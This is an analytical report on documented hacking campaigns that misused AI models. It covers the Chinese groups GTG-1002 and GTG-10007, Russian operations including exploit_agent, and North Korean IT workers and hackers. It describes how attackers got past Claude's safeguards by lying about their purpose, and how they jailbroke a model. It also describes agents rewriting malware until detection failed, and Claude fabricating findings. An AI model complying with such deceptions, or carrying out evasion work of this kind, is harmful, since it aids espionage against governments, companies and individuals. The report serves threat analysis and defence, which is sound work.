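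Anthropic originally wrote in its post that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. On 14 November, the day after publication, the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". The full report gives the lower rate, so someone probably introduced the error when summarising it. A person can't type several requests per second, but ordinary scanning software can easily send them that fast.

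### The evidence against China

Anthropic's report contains almost nothing about why the company blamed China. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times story, noted that Anthropic had not disclosed how it identified the hackers. Klein later told CyberScoop that the group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service, would probably want. He said the hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to do nothing on a Chinese holiday, and that there was further evidence he could not reveal.

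The working hours are weak evidence, because several other countries share China's time zone and hackers anywhere could keep the same hours. The holiday narrows the possibilities somewhat. The choice of targets is also inconclusive, since large technology companies and foreign ministries would interest many governments. The overlap with earlier operations could be much stronger evidence, depending on what overlapped, but Anthropic has not published those details.

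Other descriptions of the group are more cautious. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation whose catalogue of hacking groups and their methods is widely used, lists GTG-1002 as a "likely China nexus" espionage group. Its entry closely follows Anthropic's account and does not reflect a second investigation. Graham told Congress that the Chinese Communist Party had sponsored the group, but in September 2026 Anthropic referred to a "suspected state-sponsored" campaign, which is weaker than "high confidence". The company has not announced a change of mind, and the later phrase may just be loose writing.

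The day after the report came out, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian, who was not familiar with it, objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking. Beijing routinely rejects such accusations, so his denial is weak evidence about who was responsible. His complaint about evidence was harder to dismiss because Western security researchers were making much the same one.

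Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at the technology company Cisco, told CyberScoop that Chinese state hackers have access to private models, so it seemed strange that they would use an American one whose owner was likely to catch them. She suggested that they had wanted to be seen, perhaps to show Washington what they could do. That seems less likely given that the group tried to hide its connections and lied to Claude about its purpose. The hackers may have thought that Claude was the best tool available and that a few weeks of access would be worth the risk.

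### The critics' case

Security companies that investigate an intrusion usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses or malware fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Anthropic published none, so, as Murray points out, organisations could not use the report to check whether the same hackers had attacked them. One security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

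Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, also objected that the hackers' techniques were ordinary and that defenders already had ways to detect them. Anthropic's account supports him on the first point. The group relied overwhelmingly on publicly available penetration-testing software, and Graham told Congress that Anthropic had seen no new attack methods.

The critics also pointed to the low success rate. Murray suggested that Claude's invented results might explain why so many of the intrusions failed, and doubted that the attackers had got the software to work more reliably than it does for other people. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, similarly did not believe that the attackers could make AI models do things that nobody else could, according to remarks quoted in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

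Some critics suspected Anthropic's motives. The researcher Daniel Card called the report a marketing stunt, and TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* describes a wider suspicion that the company had exaggerated what its product could do. The story was certainly useful to Anthropic. The report advises security teams to experiment with AI for defence, which Anthropic sells, and Graham's statement to Congress described the case and called for keeping advanced chips from China.

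If the critics are right, the hackers used an AI agent to run ordinary tools, failed most of the time and had to check all its results, and Anthropic then announced a turning point in the history of hacking without releasing its evidence. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but shared part of this concern. She wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had stepped in or how reliable the results had been.

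Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology companies, research laboratories and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them to the public. Sharing them privately may have helped some of the likely victims, but it did not help organisations outside those circles, and it left readers unable to test the attribution. Investigators sometimes have good reasons to withhold an indicator, for example because hackers will abandon a server once they know it is being watched, but Anthropic had already banned the accounts, so the group must have known that it had been caught.

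The objection that the hackers used ordinary tools has a better answer. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, argues that the framework was the innovation and the choice of hacking tools hardly mattered. Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, thought the campaign looked more like a research project on using AI for espionage than a regular intelligence operation, and that public tools were to be expected in such a project. If the operators did pass their access to other teams, as Anthropic suspects, the project also had practical uses. Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter, similarly said at the same congressional hearing as Graham that the methods might not be new, but that having AI coordinate a complete operation was a meaningful change.

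Uren also explains why a state might tolerate an unreliable agent. A service seeking trade secrets can choose among many companies, so a blunder against one matters little if its agents are attacking thirty. But a service trying to spy on a single well-guarded leader cannot risk the same mistake. Uren therefore expects countries that hack widely and accept a high risk of discovery, such as China and North Korea, to adopt these methods sooner than Western agencies. On this view, a success rate of about one in eight is much less embarrassing than the critics suggest.

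Anthropic's interest in publicity is a reason to be careful with phrases such as "fundamental shift", but not much of a reason to think it invented the campaign. The story was unflattering, because the company had to admit that hackers got past its safeguards with a simple lie and used its product against governments. David Agranovich, who founded the team at Meta that disrupts such groups and now works at Google, later warned that companies would stop sharing these cases if they got only blame for it.

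### What later evidence settled

Tentler's doubt now looks the weakest. Even in 2025 there was evidence against it, because legitimate testers were getting similar results. Researchers at New York University had used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. In December, Coates told Congress about a Stanford experiment in which an AI agent searched a live network for flaws and did better than nine out of ten professional testers. About 82% of the flaws it reported were real.

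By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working among every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. It also reported that free, publicly available frameworks now provide much of what GTG-1002 had to build. If so, attackers can now download the hardest part of the 2025 operation, and the human labour that went into building the framework is no longer a good reason to discount the threat.

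Anthropic has also become somewhat more open. Martin (2026) writes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that security experts largely applauded its September 2026 report, which included indicators of compromise, but that Anthropic still gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse.

Later cases make the technical account of GTG-1002 much easier to believe, but they don't show who ran it. The attribution and the 80–90% estimate still rest on evidence that Anthropic has not published.

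### The Changsha group

The September 2026 report describes another Chinese operation, which Anthropic calls GTG-10007. Its operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates studying computing and communications engineering at a university in Hunan. The report does not name the students or the university, or explain how Anthropic identified them.

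GTG-10007 ran several projects at once. Some AI agents scouted foreign governments' networks or attempted intrusions, while others developed malware, looked for new software flaws or collected documents. A lead agent divided the larger jobs among many others. The system saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, and parts of it kept running while the operators were away. This setup was more permanent than the one Anthropic had described in GTG-1002, where an operator started each intrusion by entering a target.

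The group targeted about fifty organisations in fields including education, energy, healthcare and finance, as well as several government agencies. Anthropic describes three successes. The hackers copied hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education technology company. They got into a retail company's live systems and showed that they could change them. They also obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

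The most unusual part of the operation was its research into flaws in security products. The group studied a major product that organisations use to detect intrusions, found several previously unknown flaws, and confirmed them in its own lab. Such products are attractive targets because they usually have wide access to the systems they protect, and an attacker who disables one may be able to work undetected.

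Another project examined network appliances, the specialised devices that control or protect a connection. Claude studied copies of the devices' software, suggested where it might have flaws and wrote code to exploit them. It then tested the code on lab copies of the devices and revised it until it worked. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

The dozen or more findings were possible flaws, and some may turn out to be harmless or already known. Claude had given GTG-1002 plenty of false discoveries. GTG-10007 guarded against this by telling its agents to provide evidence and by testing their ideas. Anthropic says the wider research effort produced working exploits for several families of appliances, but its account of the case does not include how many of the findings survived testing or whether the manufacturers have fixed the flaws.

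Even a few genuine zero-days a month would be valuable to a small group. This group could have used them in a separate project, in which it tried to exploit the same kinds of appliances at government organisations in several countries. Anthropic does not report that any of these attempts succeeded through a zero-day.

### Students, security firms and the state

Anthropic calls GTG-10007 an espionage operation but does not call it state-sponsored. The group's choice of targets is some evidence of a link to the Chinese state. Its agents scouted government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, which offer little quick profit to an ordinary thief.

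The document collection suggests the same thing. Thirteen agents ran on a schedule and gathered publicly available material, including US military and government web pages, military doctrine and reporting on regional defence. Other software summarised and scored the documents in the style of intelligence reports, then delivered them to a portal. The portal suggests that somebody was meant to read the results, possibly a government client, but possibly an employer, a prospective buyer or the operators themselves. Anthropic says that the material matched the priorities of state intelligence, but this does not show that a state received it.

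The choice of victims is also hard to explain. Anthropic says that when the operators took a direct part in intrusions, they concentrated "exclusively" on victims inside China. The group also scouted more than a dozen Chinese companies. A foreign intelligence service has no obvious need for the records of Chinese students, although a domestic security agency might. The operators may have been stealing data to sell, or practising on targets they knew. They may have had permission to test some of the companies, but that would hardly explain why they copied student data in bulk.

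Anthropic's account also seems contradictory, because the agency that lost citizens' records was in Southeast Asia. The automated system may have retrieved the records without an operator taking over, or the agency may have left them exposed, but Anthropic doesn't say which. Without an explanation, the statement about Chinese victims is a poor basis for deciding whether the group was spying abroad or mainly breaking into systems at home.

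One of the students had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing with QiAnXin, another one, for a job in offensive cyber operations. At least one of the operators therefore had professional experience and was already good enough to be considered for specialist work. This makes "undergraduates" a slightly misleading label, since readers may picture amateurs whom AI had turned into spies.

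It does not show that either company knew about the operation, let alone directed it. Internships are temporary, and being interviewed for a job doesn't mean being hired. Security companies in many countries employ people to attack systems, because customers pay to have their defences tested. A student could also have collected zero-days to sell or to impress an employer, without instructions from a government.

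Andrew Ogles, the congressman who chaired the hearing at which Graham testified, said that China closely integrates its government, military, universities and private companies. If that is right, it is easy to imagine a link between the two students and an intelligence service. But the same is true of a great many Chinese computer science students, so his description doesn't establish what these two were doing. Anthropic would need more specific evidence, such as payments, orders from an official or stolen data on a government server, and it has published none.

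The evidence suggests that GTG-10007 was a capable group, probably in Changsha, whose foreign work would have been useful to the Chinese state. It is unclear whether the group worked for the state, hoped to, or merely had similar interests. Outsiders can do little to settle this because Anthropic has not named the victims or the security product.

### A similar case seen by Google

Both accounts come from Anthropic, but Google Threat Intelligence Group has also seen a suspected China-linked hacker work in a similar way. In May 2026 it reported that the hacker had used AI agents against a Japanese technology company and a well-known East Asian cybersecurity platform.

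The hacker combined two publicly available systems. One explored the targets' networks and kept a lasting record of what it found, which let it switch between scanning tools based on its own reasoning. The other used several agents to look for flaws and check whether they were real. Google concluded that such systems could search for weaknesses on a large scale with little human oversight. Six months earlier, Anthropic had described a similar division between exploring a network and checking for flaws, and a similar reliance on public tools.

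Google's analysts also noticed hackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude Code that contained more than 85,000 real examples of software flaws, which a Chinese platform had collected from security researchers between 2010 and 2016. The add-on was meant to make the model approach unfamiliar code more like an experienced specialist. Google reported this as part of a broader interest in AI-assisted flaw research among groups associated with China and North Korea. Anthropic says GTG-10007's agents similarly consulted a growing library of known flaws, but Google does not connect the two cases.

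Google's evidence is independent in that its own investigators gathered it, but the company has commercial interests at stake. It competes with Anthropic in AI models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through Google Cloud. It also sells security services, so it shares Anthropic's interest in persuading customers that the threat is serious.

Google also gives much less detail about the Japanese case. It does not say which model powered the agents, why it suspects a link to China or how much a person had to do. It describes reconnaissance and the search for flaws, but does not report that the hacker got into either organisation.

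## A Russian espionage campaign against Ukraine and Europe

According to CyberScoop, the most extensive hacking case in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved a group that spied mainly on Ukraine and other European countries. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and cautiously links it to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments tie to Russian foreign intelligence. One GTG-20006 operator, a Russian speaker, used the handle "JackPoterz".

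### What the group stole

GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and defence companies. Most were in Ukraine or elsewhere in Europe, with a few in the Middle East, Asia and North Africa. Anthropic counts organisations that appeared in the hackers' plans as well as those they attacked, so the total is not a reliable measure of how many they broke into.

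Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats were the most frequent targets. The hackers scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. They took over WhatsApp accounts by linking them to browsers they controlled, then copied Russian and Ukrainian conversations in bulk and hid the signs that they had read them. The targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials, though Anthropic does not say whether the hackers got their messages.

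The group's other main interest was drone technology. It exported mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. The hackers spent several days reverse-engineering the system and worked out its design, parts and suppliers, as well as some details of an unreleased product. A military planner could use this information to look for weaknesses in the drone or to find suppliers its maker could not easily replace.

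The group also stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It got in mainly through device code phishing, which abuses a real sign-in method for devices that can't show a normal login page. Normally, the user reads a code off the device and types it into a web page on a phone or computer. Here, the hackers start the sign-in themselves and trick somebody into entering the code on the genuine web page, which gives the hackers access to that person's account.

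A theft in North Africa fits the pattern less well. The hackers used stolen VPN credentials to get into a government technology authority, then took over the server that managed its accounts. They copied more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies. An intelligence service could use such records to trace people or check their backgrounds, but criminals would also find them valuable. Anthropic does not explain why a group so interested in Ukraine wanted them.

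### The hotel networks and Microsoft's report

The group reached some of its targets while they were travelling. Anthropic found that the group had compromised at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels. The hackers used stolen administrator credentials to change DNS records, which devices use to find websites, so that guests' traffic went to the hackers' servers. They also prepared fake prompts to get guests to install malware. They could pick out Ukrainian officials, drone manufacturers and other people connected with Ukraine by combining data from guests' devices with guest information stolen from hotel management systems.

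The security company ReliaQuest described the hotel attacks on 23 July 2026. Four days later, ThaiCERT's *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026) listed several American cities, India and Saudi Arabia among the places affected. On 31 July, Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) attributed the attacks to Storm-2945, which Microsoft considers a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard.

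Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's. Both describe the same redirection of guests' traffic, similar false prompts and the same phishing method. One item on Anthropic's list of the group's malware has nearly the same name as a program that Microsoft found posing as a cloud synchronisation service. Microsoft was still investigating how the hackers had got into the networks, but it suspected that they had compromised services shared by many venues, because the affected networks used similar equipment and management systems. Anthropic's later finding about the WiFi companies would explain this. Microsoft published file fingerprints and server addresses, so other organisations can check part of its account against their own records.

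The two reports are not fully independent, though. Microsoft says Storm-2945 used AI to support a "significant portion" of its operations, but it also thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation, so that statement may partly reflect what the AI companies saw. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with "public reporting", and it cites Microsoft's report when it describes the hotel attacks. If "public reporting" means Microsoft's report, Anthropic's attribution adds little to Microsoft's.

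Microsoft gives some reasons of its own. Storm-2945 resembles another Midnight Blizzard subgroup in how it phishes, removes email and approaches victims through messaging apps, and in whom it targets. The hotel attacks alone would have been more ambiguous, because they had something in common with an operation by APT28, a different Russian group, that Microsoft exposed in April. Anthropic publishes less evidence but sometimes uses stronger language. It titles the case "Russian espionage" and refers to a "state espionage operator", both of which go further than its formal attribution.

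The companies also describe the victims differently. ReliaQuest thought the hackers wanted the accounts of corporate travellers, while Anthropic says they were particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine. Both could be right if the hackers redirected everybody's traffic and then chose whom to pursue.

### How the group reached Claude

Anthropic does not say how GTG-20006 got access to Claude or where its operators were. If they were in Russia, they would have had to hide their location or go through somebody else. Anthropic's report mentions VPNs, foreign phone numbers and rotated accounts, but that passage is about influence operations (covert propaganda campaigns) and is not evidence about these hackers.

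It is also unclear whether the group told Claude a false story, as GTG-1002 did, or how long it had been using Claude before Anthropic stopped it. The group used Claude Code, and its operators wrote reusable instructions for the agent's recurring tasks. They may also have used other companies' models, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said so. Anthropic often says that the group used "AI" for a task without specifying Claude, and OpenAI's help with Microsoft's investigation could mean that OpenAI had seen the group too.

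### The rebuilding of detected malware

Antivirus programs often recognise malware by a signature, a distinctive feature of a program that somebody has already analysed. A security company can write a signature once and send it to all its customers. Spies who use custom-made malware have then had to produce a new version, which may take a skilled programmer days or weeks.

GTG-20006 automated the work of getting its malware past security products. Its agents checked whether the products detected the malware. If one did, the agents identified the part that triggered detection, changed it and built a new version, repeating this until the malware went undetected. They then put the new version on disposable servers, ready for use. The operators stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

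Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back to defenders. They still have to find and analyse each new version of the malware, while the hackers pay for little more than the use of a model to make the next one. Anthropic says capable hackers can now get round detections faster than defenders develop them, "at least in theory". The qualification is needed because Anthropic does not say how often the agents rebuilt a program, how long this took or how well the new versions worked on victims' computers.

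Criminals were testing malware against antivirus programs and automatically repackaging it long before they had language models. Repackaging mostly changes the outside of a program. An AI agent can also rewrite the part that a security product flags, which used to require a programmer.

Microsoft found possible signs of the same process in the malware itself. The hackers revised their main spying program rapidly. Comments in their password-stealing program explained the author's choices and referred to the specific Microsoft detections it was supposed to avoid. Microsoft took the thorough comments and consistent style as signs that the author might have used AI. This evidence is weaker than Anthropic's records of the agents at work, but other researchers can examine the files.

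### Defences that do not depend on recognising malware

Several of the group's thefts did not depend on malware running on the victim's computer. The hackers got into mailboxes through a genuine sign-in page, got into the North African authority with stolen VPN credentials, and reached WhatsApp conversations by linking accounts. The agents' ability to rebuild malware made little difference to these thefts. Better antivirus signatures would have done little to stop them, except where malware had supplied the credentials.

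Organisations can close some of these routes. Microsoft recommends blocking device code sign-in wherever staff don't need it, which stops that kind of phishing even if the hackers rewrite their software. It also recommends passkeys, which replace passwords with a secret key, usually stored on the user's device. A passkey works only with the genuine site, so it protects against fake login pages. It may not stop device code phishing, where the victim signs in to the genuine site, so organisations need both measures. They can also automatically require more proof of identity, or cut off access, when a sign-in looks suspicious.

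The group kept its access to some organisations by registering its own devices in their cloud systems. Changing a stolen password may not remove such a device, so administrators also need to look for devices they don't recognise.

Travellers can avoid hotel WiFi by using a mobile connection. If they must use it, they can send their traffic through an encrypted tunnel to their employer's network before opening anything sensitive. Microsoft also advises them not to install updates offered by a WiFi login page. These precautions don't depend on anyone having seen the malware before.

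Security products can also look for suspicious behaviour, such as a program copying passwords out of a browser or arranging to restart itself if removed. Many of the detections Microsoft lists for the hotel campaign work this way. A rewritten program still has to do these things to be useful to a spy, but hackers can change how it does them. Microsoft found that the password stealer tried to avoid one of the company's behavioural detections and stopped the computer's antivirus signatures from updating. Behaviour is harder to disguise than a file's contents, but agents that can test their changes against a security product may still find a way past it.

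Defenders can also block the servers that malware contacts. GTG-20006 used AI to register web addresses and set up servers for its phishing, so replacing them had probably become easier as well. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest for organisations that rely on lists of known files and servers. An organisation that blocks device code sign-in doesn't have to repeat that step each time the hackers change their malware.

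### AI-written filler code

Other hackers have used AI to disguise malware in a simpler way. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that suspected Russia-linked hackers were attacking Ukrainian organisations with two malicious programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, padded with AI-written code that did nothing useful. The filler hides the malicious code and can make the program look harmless.

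The evidence that AI wrote the filler is stronger for CANFAIL. Its code contains comments that mark certain blocks as unused. Language models tend to add explanatory comments to the code they write, but a programmer using filler to hide something would be unlikely to label it. Google's analysts think the hackers probably asked a model for large amounts of inactive code and received the comments along with it.

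LONGSTREAM, which downloads other malware, contains coherent code for administrative tasks unrelated to its purpose. For example, it checks the computer's daylight saving status 32 times. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks a model likely generated this code, but a programmer could have produced the same repetition with a short script. The repetition may help defenders, who can search for programs that make this check so many times.

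Google does not identify the hackers or the model. Many open-weight models can write filler code, so the two programs are not evidence that the hackers had access to a frontier model. APT28's malware contacted a model while it ran, but Google does not report that either of these programs does.

### exploit_agent

Some scheduled jobs in GTG-20006's operation renewed stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage without supervision, but according to Anthropic, a person made each targeting decision. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a more independent system called exploit_agent. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google's analysts believe exploit_agent carried out the first attack that AI ran with no human involved at any stage.

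The analysts found exploit_agent on an exposed server, connected to several frontier models and to others that ran locally. It monitors popular web applications for security updates and compares the code before and after each update to identify the flaw it fixed. It then writes an exploit and runs it, presumably against sites that have not installed the update.

Writing an exploit from a security patch is easier than finding a zero-day, because the patch shows roughly where the flaw was. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that security researchers used language models to produce working exploits for two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software within a day of the flaws' disclosure. But AI-written exploits often fail. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits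 appeared within days, and Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. There is no published success rate for exploit_agent, although the server held data stolen from victims.

*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google as saying that, for the first time, hackers automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" without a human in the loop. This claim is narrower than "end to end", because finding and exploiting a flaw are early stages of an intrusion. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, exploring internal networks and installing webshells (hidden scripts that let an attacker control a web server), but these don't show that AI ran the later stages unattended. *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA* (Lazzaroni, 2026) refers only to "limited" human intervention and adds that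 such tools still make mistakes.

This was also probably not the first such attack. Riley notes that in September Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous system used against real targets. But Anthropic reported that month that GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminals who stole AI companies' keys, had agents that searched live web applications for flaws and exploited them without supervision. exploit_agent may be the first system of this kind that Google has seen, or the first known to work from security updates.

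Google names no group or state. The only evidence of the operator's origin is Russian comments in the code. One is an instruction to enter the API keys "right here, not in the chat". That sounds like a note from a coding assistant, so a model may have written it in the language the operator was using. Another comment calls the system a "pilot", which suggests that it was still being tested.

The stolen data suggests that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Lazzaroni notes that Google has not named the organisations or confirmed that the hackers got into all of them. A Russian intelligence service might want access to French media, but criminals attack all three kinds of site too. One of the scripts removed webshells left by other hackers, which would be useful to a criminal competing for the same servers. GTG-20006 pursued Ukrainian officials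 and military drone technology, which is much better evidence of a state's interest.

According to Markovic, Google says that automated attack systems currently "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Being noticed does less harm to a criminal who attacks many websites than to a spy who wants to keep reading a ministry's mail. This may be one reason GTG-20006 left the choice of targets to people, even though it automated so much of its work. Google expects the automated systems to become stealthier as the models improve.

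## North Korea's IT workers and hackers

North Korean programmers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names, because sanctions would stop most of these companies from hiring them openly. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* describes how their earnings pass through helpers, shell companies and money-laundering fronts to the North Korean state, which uses them to fund its military and nuclear programmes. The scheme is older than ChatGPT, but the workers now use AI at nearly every stage.

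Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about hackers, calls these workers PurpleDelta. It followed several groups, whose members probably live in China. Many have ties to the north-eastern city of Shenyang. Between late 2024 and early 2025, one group applied to more than 1,100 companies, about 80% of them in North America. The workers used at least 22 false identities, supposedly of people living in the United States, Germany or Brazil. They sent 60 or more applications a day, tracked them in spreadsheets and sometimes applied for the same job under several names.

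At least ten organisations very probably employed these workers. That is a small number for so many applications, but one worker can hold several jobs. In one recording, a worker kept up the email and chat accounts of "Patrick", who had a job at an AI company, while interviewing as "Michael Brown" at a physical therapy technology company. Some workers missed meetings at one employer to attend interviews at another, and their managers complained. Continuing to interview makes sense if they expect to lose each job fairly soon.

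Besides collecting wages, the workers recorded their employers' internal meetings. Recorded Future also sees signs of overlap between the workers and state-sponsored hackers who use fake job offers to send malware to software developers, mostly in the cryptocurrency business.

The evidence that these people are North Korean is unusually good. Some of their passwords look random but spell Korean words when typed on a Korean keyboard. One contains "Chollima", a mythical horse common in North Korean propaganda. Some workers also looked up the time in Pyongyang. Seoul is in the same time zone, so a South Korean would have little reason to look up Pyongyang's. Recorded Future lists identifiers that employers can compare with their own records.

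### From the application to the daily work

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes core operators and contractors among the users of the ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned. The core operators tried to automate writing résumés tailored to job descriptions, with consistent work histories and references. A few months earlier, OpenAI had seen such IT workers create their false identities by hand. The core operators also wrote what looked like job advertisements for contractors. The contractors filled in job applications and wrote messages asking the core operators about pay and which false identity to use.

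Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes a group that Microsoft calls Jasper Sleet, which overlaps with PurpleDelta. Its members asked AI models for names that suit a particular nationality and for the skills employers wanted. They used a face-swapping app to put their own faces into stolen identity documents and to make portraits for résumés. They sometimes used the same portrait for several people with only slight changes, and recruiters can look for this reuse.

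Interviews are harder to fake, because the worker has to answer immediately in good English. PurpleDelta's workers set up a separate version of ChatGPT for each false identity, so that its answers would fit that identity's life story. Software transcribed the interviewer's questions, and the worker pasted them into ChatGPT and read out the replies. Recorded Future has videos of workers repeating the replies word for word, even when the replies were wrong.

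The workers used to avoid appearing on video, and in September 2024 British government guidance listed refusal to do so as a possible warning sign. By January 2025 the FBI was warning that North Korean workers used face-swapping software in video interviews. Microsoft also found members of Jasper Sleet using voice-changing software to hide their accents. A video call therefore no longer gives employers much assurance of an applicant's identity.

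Once they have the job, the workers mostly ask for help with programming. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), 61% of the activity it examined was front-end development (building the parts of a website or app that users see), and 26% was other programming and scripting. In a shorter account of the same case, Anthropic (2025) says the employers included Fortune 500 technology companies.

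Nearly nine-tenths of this activity was therefore work that the employers wanted done. A request to fix a web page contains nothing harmful for a classifier to detect. Microsoft also describes members of Jasper Sleet asking for help replying to colleagues' emails, which looks just as innocent because many honest employees do the same.

OpenAI saw users ask for programs that would move a mouse automatically or keep a computer awake, possibly to make an unattended laptop seem to be in use. They also asked how to make a company laptop appear to be in the employer's country.

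### How much the workers depend on AI

Anthropic goes further than the other companies and says the workers appear unable to do basic technical tasks or communicate professionally without AI. It argues that they previously needed extensive technical training. If this is right, North Korea can fill well-paid engineering jobs with people who would once have failed the interview.

The evidence that the workers depend on AI is stronger for communication than for programming. A worker who reads out a wrong answer may not know the subject or may not have understood the English, and Recorded Future allows for both. Anthropic can see what the workers asked Claude to do but not what they could have done without it, and many competent programmers now give routine work to an AI model.

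In a recorded meeting that Recorded Future watched, a manager praised a PurpleDelta worker's code but complained about absences and poor communication. An AI model or another person may have written the code. In a different recording, someone on Telegram told a worker to look for an easy assignment because they would be away for their birthday. The workers evidently help each other, which they would have less reason to do if AI could do all their work.

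### Borrowed identities and American laptops

Companies usually send new remote employees a laptop. PurpleDelta's workers have it sent to a helper in the employer's country, who installs software that lets the workers control it from abroad. Recorded Future watched them deal with at least two such helpers. When one helper reported that an administrator had locked a laptop, the worker suggested reinstalling the operating system so that they could sell it.

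Other people let the workers use their names. A PurpleDelta worker wrote to freelance programmers, claiming to have lost access to an account on the job site Upwork and offering 10% of the earnings for the use of a programmer's account and computer. Websites linked to the group advertised for "tech representatives" in the United States and the European Union to open freelance accounts for it in return for 10–15% of the income. Some of these people may not know who they are helping.

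The workers set this up to deceive employers and job sites, but it can also deceive an AI provider. If a worker in Shenyang remotely uses ChatGPT on a laptop in a Florida home, OpenAI receives the request from that home's internet address. A residential proxy also makes the request come from a household address, but a hosted laptop is physically in Florida, so its clock and other settings are likely to match the location too.

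A lender can also get a user through checks that a proxy cannot, because the lender has a genuine identity document, a matching face, and a local phone number and bank card. If an employer gives its programmers access to Claude or ChatGPT, a North Korean it hires may get an account too. The provider's customer is then a legitimate American company, which would pass any check on its location or ownership.

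No published evidence shows how many workers reach AI models through hosted laptops or borrowed identities. OpenAI could not determine the locations or nationalities of the users it banned. Recorded Future repeatedly saw PurpleDelta's workers use a commercial VPN popular for getting past China's national firewall, and a VPN may often be enough to reach the models.

The contractors make it even harder to identify North Korean use by location. OpenAI found signs that some of the people posing as applicants were in Africa. A contractor in a country that OpenAI serves can open an account with a real address and phone number, then use it for a North Korean client.

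Using AI so heavily also risks exposing the workers. An employer sees only one applicant's résumé, but an AI provider may see the same account used to write résumés for several people and then answer interview questions for each of them. OpenAI says this let it see the whole process, and that it shared what it saw with other companies and the authorities. Anthropic found a large number of accounts using public reports and information from private partners, so its attribution rests partly on other people's work. OpenAI says only that the behaviour was consistent with known North Korean schemes.

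### What the hackers ask for

North Korean hackers also use AI models to break into computers directly. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a group known as APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts. APT45 used them to work through published software flaws one by one and to check proof-of-concept exploits, which are short programs that show how to use a flaw.

Known flaws are less valuable to attackers than zero-days, but they remain useful because many organisations take months to install security updates. Attackers must sort through a large number of published flaws, and public exploits often don't work, so this is slow even for a specialist. Google Threat Intelligence Group says AI gave APT45 a stronger collection of exploits than it could practically have managed otherwise, but does not say how many of them worked or connect them with any particular break-in.

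The main change since 2024 is scale. Microsoft says that Emerald Sleet, the North Korean group whose accounts it and OpenAI shut down that year, had also asked about publicly reported flaws, including one in a Microsoft support tool. APT45 seems to be doing the same kind of research systematically and in bulk.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that UNC2970, another North Korean group, had used AI to choose its targets by profiling staff in the defence industry. A hacker who knows about a person's work can write them a much more convincing message. Recruiters and salespeople ask AI models the same questions, so a provider can't simply refuse to answer them.

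OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote mainly in Korean. They worked on malware, scripts for extracting saved passwords from browsers, and phishing emails that seemed to come from government agencies or financial companies. Each account kept to one kind of task, such as converting browser extensions for Apple's app store or setting up a VPN server. The group may have had a specialist for each job or wanted each account to look like an ordinary programmer's.

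OpenAI considers the activity consistent with North Korean hackers but says it could not attribute the accounts independently. Its findings overlapped with a report by the security company Trellix on phishing attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions, and the hours of activity fitted the time zones of China and Korea. OpenAI's caution seems right, since most Korean speakers live in South Korea and the evidence about the choice of victims comes from Trellix. OpenAI's block on access from North Korea is hardly evidence against a link, though, because so many of the country's IT workers appear to live in China and use VPNs.

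OpenAI found no sign that ChatGPT had produced the malware in the attacks Trellix described, or that it had given the users any ability they could not have got elsewhere.

Five months later, Microsoft was more impressed by a North Korean group it calls Coral Sleet, reporting that the group's abilities grew rapidly as it used AI coding tools to write and rewrite malware. The hackers used agents to build websites for fake companies, set up servers and test their programs. They also jailbroke a model to get malicious code. Some of the code contains green ticks, red crosses and chatty comments, which, like the comments in CANFAIL, suggest that a model wrote it.

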